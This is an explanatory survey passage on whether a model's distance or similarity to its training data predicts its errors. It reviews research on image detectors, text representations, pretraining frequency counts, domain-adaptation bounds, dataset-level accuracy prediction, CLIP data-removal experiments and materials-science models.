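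The structure of the last layer helps to explain why an input's novelty is a poor predictor of error. *CORE* (2026) points out that a network's class scores reflect only the part of its final embedding that lines up with the output weights. If an input is unusual only in the remaining part, a distance score may flag it even though the difference doesn't change the network's answer. Conversely, any detector that uses only the class scores will miss an unfamiliar image that the network classifies confidently.

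Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images can cause errors on images it should be able to recognise. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes.

The best measure also depends on whether a developer wants to catch misclassified images or detect unfamiliar ones. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at catching misclassified images on both types of network. No score was consistently best at detecting unfamiliar images. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best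 on datasets close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the images grew more different. Distance does carry some information about errors, since Bonnasse-Gahot found that closer test images are more often classified correctly. Still, the output probabilities are a sensible first choice for a developer who mainly wants to catch mistakes on familiar kinds of image, because they require no stored training embeddings.

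## Text: sparse vectors and similarity to the training corpus

Hull and distance tests work only on vectors, so using them on text means converting it to vectors first. Language models split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The most direct way to write tokens as vectors is one-hot encoding, which gives each token its own coordinate and represents it with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a sequence of 20 tokens becomes a vector of a million numbers, of which 20 are 1.

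### Every sequence is a corner

One-hot vectors contain only zeros and ones, so each sequence is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner is an average of other corners. Suppose a new sequence x is a weighted average of training sequences and its first token is "the". The coordinate for "the" in the first position is 1 in x and either 0 or 1 in every training sequence. The average can equal 1 only if every training sequence with a positive weight also has a 1 there, and so also starts with "the". The same is true of every other position, so each sequence with a positive weight must be identical to x.

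The hull test therefore places a new sequence inside the hull only if the training data contain an exact copy of it, so a search for duplicates would give the same result. Few new sequences will have a copy. There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible sequences of 20 tokens, while a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of them, one starting at each token. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any corpus.

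Distance is hardly more informative. Two sequences that differ in m positions are √(2m) apart, so distance depends only on the number of mismatches. If every word is one token, "the drug is safe" is equally far from "the drug is harmless" and "the drug is lethal". "The drug is safe now" and "today the drug is safe" mean nearly the same thing but differ in all five positions, so they are as far apart as two five-token sequences can be. Shifting a handwritten digit by a pixel causes the same problem for images.

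### Counting words instead

Word counts remove the dependence on position. Each text becomes a vector whose coordinates record how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in the text. People usually compare these vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for texts with no words in common.

"The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" contradict each other, but they share four words. Their bag-of-words vectors have lengths √4 and √5, so their cosine is 4/(√4 × √5) = 0.89. "Physician treated children" and "doctor healed kids" mean nearly the same thing, but their cosine is 0 because they share no words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" describe different events, but their cosine is 1 because the vectors ignore word order.

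A count vector can be an average of others, so a text no longer has to duplicate a training text to be inside the hull. For example, the count vector for "very good" is halfway between those for "very very" and "good good". But averaging word counts has no particular connection with the meanings of the texts, so being inside this hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will understand the new text.

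### Four substitutes

Researchers who compare text with a training corpus mostly use other measures. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often words, tokens or short runs of them (n-grams) occur in two collections. If P(w) is the share of the new texts' tokens that are w, and Q(w) is its share in the corpus, then

KL = sum over w of P(w) × ln(P(w)/Q(w)).

KL divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as the difference between them increases. For a vocabulary of two words, with shares of 50% and 50% in the new texts and 90% and 10% in the corpus, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Calculating it doesn't require a neural network. It suits whole datasets better than individual inputs, because a single sentence has too few words to give reliable shares.

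A separate neural network produces sentence embeddings, and the cosine between two of them measures how similar the texts are. Comparing embeddings can identify paraphrases. MAUVE compares two whole collections by measuring how similarly their texts' embeddings are distributed. A higher MAUVE score means the collections are more similar.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For n tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, each based on the tokens before it,

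perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n ).

Four tokens with probabilities of ½, ½, ⅛ and ⅛ have a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers treat low perplexity as a sign that the text resembles the training data.

Perplexity is model-dependent because it is computed with the language model under study. Embedding cosine and MAUVE normally use a second model, and texts that are similar under that model may not be similar under the first. It is reasonable for a sentence-embedding model to give "What is 23 times 18?" and "What is 24 times 18?" nearly the same embedding, but a language model may answer only one of them correctly.

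### Does similarity to the corpus predict accuracy?

Many researchers have assumed that a language model does better on text that resembles its pretraining corpus, the text it first learns from. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) call this the similarity hypothesis in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, and test it on models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Pythia-6.9B was trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text, and T5 v1.1 XL on C4, which contains 365 million web documents. Flan-T5 XL was further trained on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. Both corpora are public, so Yauney et al. could use Sentence-T5 embeddings to compare a test example with every document.

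The researchers first varied similarity while keeping the task the same. Pythia had to decide whether each of 1,000 posts came from an online forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. They translated the posts into several languages with Google Translate. They also used XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. For the forum posts, the English version was by far the closest to the Pile in KL divergence and gave the highest accuracy. When they translated only part of each text, accuracy tended to fall as the translated share rose.

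Similarity tracks accuracy in this setting, but the divergence mainly separated English from the other languages, which it was too coarse to rank. Anyone who knew that Pythia was trained mostly on English could have predicted the result without measuring similarity.

The harder test used multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult problems. Yauney and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, then computed the rank correlation across tasks between each similarity measure and these scores. The table shows results for prompts with no solved examples, except in the last column, where the prompts contained two.

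| Measure | Sign if the hypothesis holds | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL | Flan-T5 XL, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of word pairs | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 | −0.64 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Cosine with the closest document | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Mean cosine with the closest 1,000 | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.12 |
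| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

The full comparison has 30 correlations, including those for T5 with two examples. At the usual 5% significance level, one or two out of 30 would look significant by chance, so Yauney and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and lowers the p-value threshold to 0.0017. None of the correlations meets that threshold, not even the −0.67 for Flan-T5, which has a p-value of 0.005.

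This null result is weaker than it looks because the comparison included at most 16 tasks. With so few, a correlation must be about 0.7 in absolute value to pass the corrected threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderately strong relationship. The researchers acknowledge that the correction reduces their chance of finding one. Flan-T5's correlation of −0.67 may therefore reflect a real effect, especially since it was the best of the three models, and we can't tell which tasks are easier for a model that does badly on all of them. But Flan-T5 had also trained on 1,800 tasks that aren't part of C4, so its good scores may have little to do with C4.

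### Individual examples

Comparing examples within one task avoids differences in difficulty between tasks. Yauney and colleagues took up to 100 examples from each BIG-bench Lite task and found the most similar document to each one in the entire training corpus. The examples that Pythia got right weren't significantly closer to the Pile than those it got wrong, and T5 showed no consistent pattern with C4 either.

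They repeated the test with a T5 model of 3 billion parameters fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of standard language tasks. For 250 validation examples per task, accuracy was unrelated to an example's similarity to the closest pretraining document or to the closest fine-tuning example, even though the fine-tuning examples came from the same task. These similarities were computed with embeddings from Sentence-T5, while Bonnasse-Gahot's positive result for images used embeddings from the network he was testing.

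The similarity measures were also inconsistent with one another. If MAUVE and the highest cosine measured the same property, they should rank tasks in roughly the same order, especially since both used Sentence-T5 embeddings. Their rank correlation was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but neither shows the expected agreement. Describing a task as "similar to the training data" is therefore incomplete without naming the measure.

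Another experiment used the same forum posts but asked Pythia whether each post was written before or after noon. The posts' similarity to the Pile therefore barely changed, but accuracy fell to chance. The posts rarely contain the information needed to answer, and a measure of the text alone cannot reflect the change from an easy question to a nearly impossible one.

Yauney and colleagues found evidence against using these particular measures as general predictors for models of this size, but they do not claim to have disproved the similarity hypothesis. All the English benchmarks may be so close to both corpora that the remaining differences hardly matter, and another measure might work better. Similarity may also matter more for larger models, so the results don't settle the question for today's much larger ones.

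Similarity can still help developers choose training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a simple classifier to recognise the top 10%, and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the corpus. The improvement in the title is consistent with the null result for individual examples, because training on better-matched documents can raise the average score even if similarity is a poor predictor of which questions the model gets right.

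### Counting numbers

More specific measures have done better. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers occur in the Pile and tested whether the counts predict accuracy in arithmetic. They had GPT-J-6B, the largest model they tested, multiply or add a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. They then ranked the first numbers by frequency and subtracted average accuracy on the rarest tenth from average accuracy on the most common tenth.

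With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points between multiplications starting with 24 and those starting with 23. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so complete absence from the data doesn't explain the gap.

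These gaps are based on counts of only the first number in the question, which a user could compute without knowing the answer. When Razeghi and colleagues instead counted how often the first number and the correct answer occurred within five words of each other, the gap for multiplication rose to 89.9 points. A user couldn't use that count to flag errors on new questions, because computing it requires the correct answer.

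The researchers do not claim that frequency causes the gap. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, which could explain part of the gap even if frequency had no effect. The difference between 23 and 24 is harder to explain this way, because they are nearly the same size. There can also be no gap once a model gets everything right. When GPT-J converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero, it reached 99.6% accuracy with eight examples, and frequency no longer made any difference.

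### Counting facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, applied the same idea to factual questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used software that recognises which person, place or thing a piece of text refers to, and ran it for about three weeks over 2.1 terabytes of text.

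Accuracy rose strongly with the number of relevant documents. On TriviaQA, BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. A second set of questions gave similar results. The count is only a rough measure of relevance. In a manual check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

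Rare facts might simply make harder questions, but Kandpal and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this explanation:

- People who could consult the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.
- The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again from scratch without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents.

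The second result is good evidence that the documents themselves improve accuracy, which a correlation alone can't show. But the effect applies to answers from memory. When the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia passage in the prompt, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones.

Like the count of numbers with their products, this count can be computed only if the correct answer is known. Counting only the entity in the question doesn't require the answer, and that count also correlates with accuracy overall. But the correlation disappears among questions whose question and answer entities occur together in fewer than five documents. The count available in advance therefore doesn't predict accuracy on the rarest facts, where a warning would be most useful.

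More recent models show similar patterns. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether OLMo models can recall it, and that this relationship emerges early in training and then grows stronger. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) finds that how often a fact's two entities occur together correlates at 0.82 with how simply such models represent the relation between them. The correlations for the frequencies of the separate entities are lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. This supports counting pairs, though the result concerns the models' representations and not their accuracy.

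### How much does a count say about one question?

A trend that is strong across groups of questions can still predict the result on any single question poorly. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. They asked for the same fact using different names for the same entity, and counted how often the entity occurs under any name and how often each name occurs.

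Both counts correlated with accuracy in every model whose training data the researchers could search. To separate the two effects, they computed partial correlations, which measure each count's relationship with accuracy after removing what the other count explains. For OLMo 2 32B, the partial correlation was 0.064 for the entity and 0.083 for the name. The entity count therefore accounts for less than half a percent of the remaining variation. The two counts overlap, so together they probably explain more than these figures show, but they leave most of the differences in accuracy between questions unexplained.

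For the entity count, the partial correlation also falls as OLMo 2 grows, from 0.132 at 1 billion parameters to 0.064 at 32 billion. The correlation for the name doesn't fall, so the drop isn't clear evidence that frequency stops mattering in larger models.

Changing only the name used for an entity can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave "actor" when Nishida and colleagues used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on another set of questions, 23.7% of pairs that differed only in the name had one right and one wrong answer. Changes in spelling or punctuation affected the answers less than abbreviations and alternative names did. A count that combines all of an entity's names is the same for both questions in a pair, so it can't predict which one the model gets wrong.

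### Why a count can work where similarity fails

A count of relevant documents measures how often the information needed for an answer appears in the training data, whereas embedding similarity also reflects topic, style and format. An essay on Dante's poetry may be among the closest documents to the question about his birthplace without mentioning Florence. The similarity of the closest document also does not reflect how many documents state the fact. Ten such documents can give the same highest cosine similarity as 10,000, but BLOOM's accuracy more than doubled over that range.

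The counts also come from studies that each look at one kind of question, in which a particular number or fact is clearly important. It's much less obvious what to count for a logic puzzle or a request to summarise a contract. Razeghi and colleagues expect it to be difficult to choose suitable terms for other kinds of reasoning.

In the training data of Olmo 3 7B, the item most similar to a CodeForces programming problem often did not supply what was needed to solve it, even when another item did. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched this data for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words or otherwise supply what is needed to solve it. The single closest match in the embedding space was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems, but the 100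 closest matches in each training dataset included a duplicate for 75.9%.

They then fine-tuned the model on either artificial semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions or the non-duplicate corpus items closest to the benchmark. The table gives accuracy on the original questions. For the models trained on duplicates, this covers only the other half of the questions.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | MBPP (short programs) |
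|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Closest items that aren't duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

The closest non-duplicates gave no clear benefit on any benchmark and hurt performance on ZebraLogic. Semantic duplicates helped on two of the three benchmarks. The comparison is less clear for MuSR, because even the closest items in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with its questions. Some of the gain may come from the worked solutions, which a stronger model wrote, since better solutions led to larger gains.

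On MuSR, accuracy was practically the same on questions whose reworded duplicates were in the fine-tuning data as on those whose duplicates weren't. The model seems to have learned something that applied to the whole benchmark, such as its format or a general method. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of adding data, so their experiment doesn't directly test whether similarity predicts accuracy, but it shows that adding similar text need not improve a model's answers.

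### Distance and trained confidence

Distance can also help to judge a model's estimate of whether it will be right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* fine-tuned ten language models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The study measures distance to the 100 nearest questions in the fine-tuning data, not in the pretraining corpus.

Before fine-tuning, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on test questions. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.73. But the trained confidence didn't always follow accuracy. On some questions it was closer to output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on a few options, whether or not they are correct:

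consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / ln(number of options).

Entropy is greatest when all options are equally likely, which makes consistency 0. Suppose a model gives 91% to a wrong option and 3% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on this question, defined as the probability of the correct option, is 0.03, but its consistency is 0.71. If its trained confidence is 0.60, it differs from accuracy by 0.57 and from consistency by 0.11. The study subtracts the second gap from the first, which gives 0.46. The result is positive when confidence is closer to consistency and negative when it is closer to accuracy.

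Across 38,581 test questions, each compared with five training sets, this difference had a correlation of 0.49 with distance. Confidence tended to follow accuracy on questions near the fine-tuning questions and consistency on questions farther away. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and general science questions.

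The distance therefore predicts how trustworthy the trained confidence is, not whether the answer is right. On a distant question, the model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer because it would give the same answer every time. Part of the correlation may come from differences between subjects, since the arithmetic questions are unusually similar to one another. The study also used only one embedding model, and the relationship might be weaker or stronger with another.

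## Distances between whole datasets as predictors of accuracy

A hospital considering an X-ray classifier developed at another hospital may have thousands of images of its own patients but no diagnoses to check the classifier's answers against. It needs to know how many images the classifier gets wrong, not which ones, so a distance could be useful even if it poorly predicts errors on individual images.

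### A bound on the error

Researchers call the population that supplied the training data the source, and the population of new inputs the target. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on a classifier's target error, which *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives as

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + β.

The bound applies to every classifier in a chosen family, such as all networks with the same architecture. Source error is the share of source inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and a developer can measure it on held-out data.

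*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the divergence depends on how often classifiers in the family disagree. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair in the family. If two classifiers disagree on 4% of the first hospital's images and 16% of the second's, half the divergence is at least 12 percentage points. Estimating the divergence requires images from both hospitals but no diagnoses.

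The last term, β, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier h in the family can achieve:

β = min over h of (source error of h + target error of h).

The proof compares the classifier of interest with h*, the classifier that achieves β. The classifier of interest can be wrong about a target input only if h* is also wrong about it or the two disagree, so its target error is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree about a source input only if at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 12 points and β is 3%, the target error is at most 20%.

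The hospital can't calculate β, because it would need to know how often h* is wrong about its own patients. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that quantifying this kind of term usually requires at least some labelled target data. With enough labels, the hospital could measure the classifier's error directly and wouldn't need a bound. In practice, people assume β is small.

### Same inputs, opposite answers

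Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a school grade from 1 to 6 is in the better or worse half of the scale. The best grade is 1 in Germany and 6 in Switzerland. If all six grades are equally common in both countries, the two sets of inputs have the same distribution, so the divergence and any other distance between them are zero.

A classifier that has learned the German system perfectly has a source error of 0% and a target error of 100%. The bound still holds because β is 100%. Any rule that is right about a grade in one country is wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%, and the bound is 0 + 0 + 100%. Complete reversals are rare, but two hospitals may well use different thresholds for calling a scan abnormal.

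The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large divergence doesn't show that the error is high. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* interprets a similar bound as meaning that a classifier generalises less well as the divergence and β grow, which the bound doesn't show. For large networks, the bound may allow any error at all. This happens if the family contains two networks that agree on every source image and disagree on every target image, because half the divergence is then 100%.

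Developers sometimes train a network to make source and target embeddings hard to tell apart, which reduces the divergence. But feature collapse can also make two whole datasets look alike, just as it can two single inputs. In the extreme case, the network could give every image the same embedding. The divergence would then be zero, but with ten equally common classes every classifier would be wrong 90% of the time on both datasets, so β would be 180%. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an observation of a milder case in practice, where β was much higher for the embeddings of a network trained to make the two datasets hard to tell apart than for those of an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50.

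### Predicting accuracy from the Fréchet distance

Calculating the divergence exactly would mean searching through every pair of classifiers, so researchers use simpler distances. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Weijian Deng and Liang Zheng used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of two sets of embeddings:

FD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

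Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For embeddings with a single coordinate, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the means are 0 and 3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the result is 9 + 1 = 10.

Deng and Zheng needed many labelled datasets to learn how accuracy depends on this distance, so they made their own. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 12 kinds of object in photographs from the COCO dataset. They then made each of 1,600 datasets by replacing the backgrounds of other COCO photographs and applying three random alterations, such as rotation or a change of colour. They also made 3,000 datasets of altered MNIST digits for a small digit classifier. The embeddings came from each classifier's last hidden layer, so the distance depends on the model.

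Across the altered datasets, distance and accuracy had a very strong rank correlation, about −0.91. But all the datasets for each classifier were altered copies of the same images, so distance may mostly reflect how severe the alterations were.

Deng and Zheng then fitted a straight line to the altered datasets and used it to predict accuracy on five real ones. They also trained a small neural network that took the distance, the means and a summary of the covariances as input. For comparison, they counted the images for which the classifier's confidence (its highest class probability) was above 70%.

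| Test set | True accuracy | Predicted from distance | Predicted from distance, means and covariances | Share with confidence above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 90.2% |

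Predictions based on distance alone ranked the three photograph collections in the reverse of their true order of accuracy. Caltech was the farthest from the training data and the easiest to classify. Deng and Zheng explain that its photographs show prominent objects against simple backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but unlike the cluttered scenes in COCO. Three datasets are too few to estimate a correlation, but Caltech shows how a dataset can be far from the training data and still be easy to classify.

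The neural network did better, probably because the means and covariances contain information about the direction of the change as well as its size. Simple confidence was best on photographs and worst on digits. Raising the confidence threshold from 70% to 90% increased the typical error on photographs from 1.5 to 7 points, and a user without labels can't tell which threshold to choose.

### Distance against confidence

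Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, compared distances with confidence as predictors of accuracy for 12 networks trained on ImageNet. Their own measure, the difference of confidences, is a network's average confidence on ordinary test images minus its average confidence on the new ones. Suppose a network is 76% accurate on ordinary images, with an average confidence of 80%, and its average confidence on new images is 60%. Its confidence has fallen by 20 points, so the simplest version of the method predicts an accuracy of 56%. Using average confidence directly would predict 60%, which is too high if the network is as overconfident on new images as it is on ordinary ones.

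In the main version, they fitted a line relating the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy, and did the same for several distances. These included the Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy, which in this study was the distance between the average embeddings. Another was the AUROC of a linear classifier trained to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. They fitted every line on ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, weather effects and digital distortions, then tested it on different kinds of images. The table gives the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

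| Method | Other artificial changes, mostly blurs | Six natural datasets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy doesn't change | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 8 | 9 | 48 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 39 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11 | 71 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10 | 74 |
| Classifier that separates the datasets | 4.2 | 21 | 94 |

The natural datasets include newly collected photographs, frames from videos, sketches, and renditions such as paintings. The Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as the difference of confidences on the artificial changes, but its average error roughly tripled on the natural datasets, where it did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. The Fréchet distance was still about twice as good there as assuming that accuracy would stay the same.

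Every distance in the study was computed from the network's own embeddings, so the study doesn't compare raw data with the model. It shows that a line fitted to one kind of change may be wrong for another, even when both measures come from the model. For example, the classifier that separates the datasets responds to any difference it can detect between sketches and photographs, whether or not that difference affects the network's answers.

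Guillory and colleagues also fitted the lines on natural datasets and tested them on artificial changes. The Fréchet distance did best in this test, with errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points on two groups of changes, compared with 7.0 and 9.6 for the difference of confidences. The advantage of confidence therefore depends on which data are available for fitting, though predicting accuracy under natural changes matters most in practice.

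Accuracy estimates based on confidence tended to be too optimistic for the natural datasets, and every method failed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Average confidence is a poor indicator of mistakes that a network makes confidently.

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, predicted accuracy on new images without using those images. They measured how serious a network's mistakes are on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using a hierarchy of classes in which confusing two breeds of dog is a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a lorry. Across 75 models and five altered versions of ImageNet, this measure correlated strongly and linearly with accuracy on the altered images. It helps to choose between models, but a given model gets the same value whatever the new dataset is, so the measure can't show whether that model will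 do better at one hospital than at another.

### Removing the closest images from CLIP's training data

Correlations across datasets, like those Yauney and colleagues calculated across language tasks, don't show whether similarity to the training data causes higher accuracy. Removing the most similar training examples and retraining the model can show this. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP classifies an image by finding the best match among captions such as "a photo of a dog".

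CLIP does unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the ImageNet classes, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs do poorly on both. But CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of images from the web, which include many sketches. Researchers found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train CLIP models, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

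Similarity, measured as the cosine between embeddings from a separate CLIP model, tracked accuracy closely. CLIP classified about 35% of sketches correctly when the most similar training image had a cosine of 0.38, and up to 69% when it was almost identical. This is some of the best evidence that nearest-neighbour distance can predict errors on single images. However, a sketch of a common object in a common style may have close neighbours and also be easier to recognise, so the correlation doesn't show how much the neighbours themselves contribute.

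Mayilvahanan and colleagues added ImageNet's training set to a version of LAION without duplicates, giving 201 million images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one was. They then trained CLIP from scratch.

| Training data | Images removed | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
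|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | none | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without the closest matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without the closest matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without the closest matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing about 4% of the images lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, so the close matches do help, but most of its accuracy remained. According to a trend that the researchers cite, a network trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs should get about 14% of the sketches right. The reduced LAION set and ImageNet are equally similar to every sketch by the nearest-neighbour measure, yet the accuracies differ by about 30 points, so nearest-neighbour similarity can't explain the gap. The training images may not explain all of it either, because the models also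 differ in how they learn, with CLIP using captions.

The researchers noted that they had removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but had left sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues returned to this problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) and tried to remove whole visual styles. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest of the dataset.

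At least 6.4% of the images in the reduced set from the earlier experiment were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before the removal. CLIP had therefore still learned from about 12 million renditions. In ImageNet's training set, at least 0.4% of the images were renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP only on 57 million LAION images that their classifier identified with high precision as natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that examples from the same visual domain account for a significant part of CLIP's success, and that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

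The two studies seem to conflict because they removed different training images. A sketch of a cat may help CLIP recognise a sketch of a dog even if the two are far apart in the embedding space. The nearest-neighbour measure leaves out the millions of more distant sketches, which the second study suggests matter a great deal. Familiarity with the training data therefore does affect accuracy, but the distance to the closest training image is a poor measure of it.

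### New materials that weren't new to the model

The strongest case for distance comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a crystal's formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when the crystal forms from its elements. They created more than 700 tests, each by holding back every material of one kind, such as those containing magnesium or having a particular symmetry, and training on the rest.

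Most of these tests were easier than they sound. The researchers scored predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of its atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the held-back elements. A simpler model made of decision trees did so for 68%. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 on every test that held back a space group, a detailed class of crystal symmetry. The main failures came when hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen was held back.

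To explain the difference, Li and colleagues looked at where the test materials lay relative to the training data. For ALIGNN they used its learned embeddings, and for the tree-based models they used hand-designed descriptors, such as chemical attributes and features of the atoms' surroundings. They reduced these vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, then estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. They counted a test material as covered if this density was above a fixed threshold.

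With magnesium held back, 76% of the magnesium compounds were covered, and the other 24% had a much lower R². With oxygen held back, 87% of the oxygen compounds were not covered and had an R² close to 0, while the covered ones had an R² above 0.9. Coverage thus separated good predictions from bad ones within a single test as well as between tests. Results were similar with the human-designed descriptors. With a whole row of the periodic table held back, 93% of the test materials were covered, and the tree-based model predicted them well.

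These results depend on how the model represents an element. ALIGNN and the tree-based models describe elements by attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data can still resemble familiar ones. A language model given text descriptions of the crystals did worst on most of the tests with a new element. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats each element's symbol as a separate token with no built-in similarity to the others, much as one-hot encoding does.

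Coverage was less reliable for individual materials. The average error fell as density rose, but the researchers acknowledge that the correlation is imperfect. Balestriero and colleagues also showed that flattening embeddings to two dimensions can make points look surrounded when they aren't. ALIGNN's embeddings exist only after training, but a laboratory could still use them to check new materials before measuring their energies.

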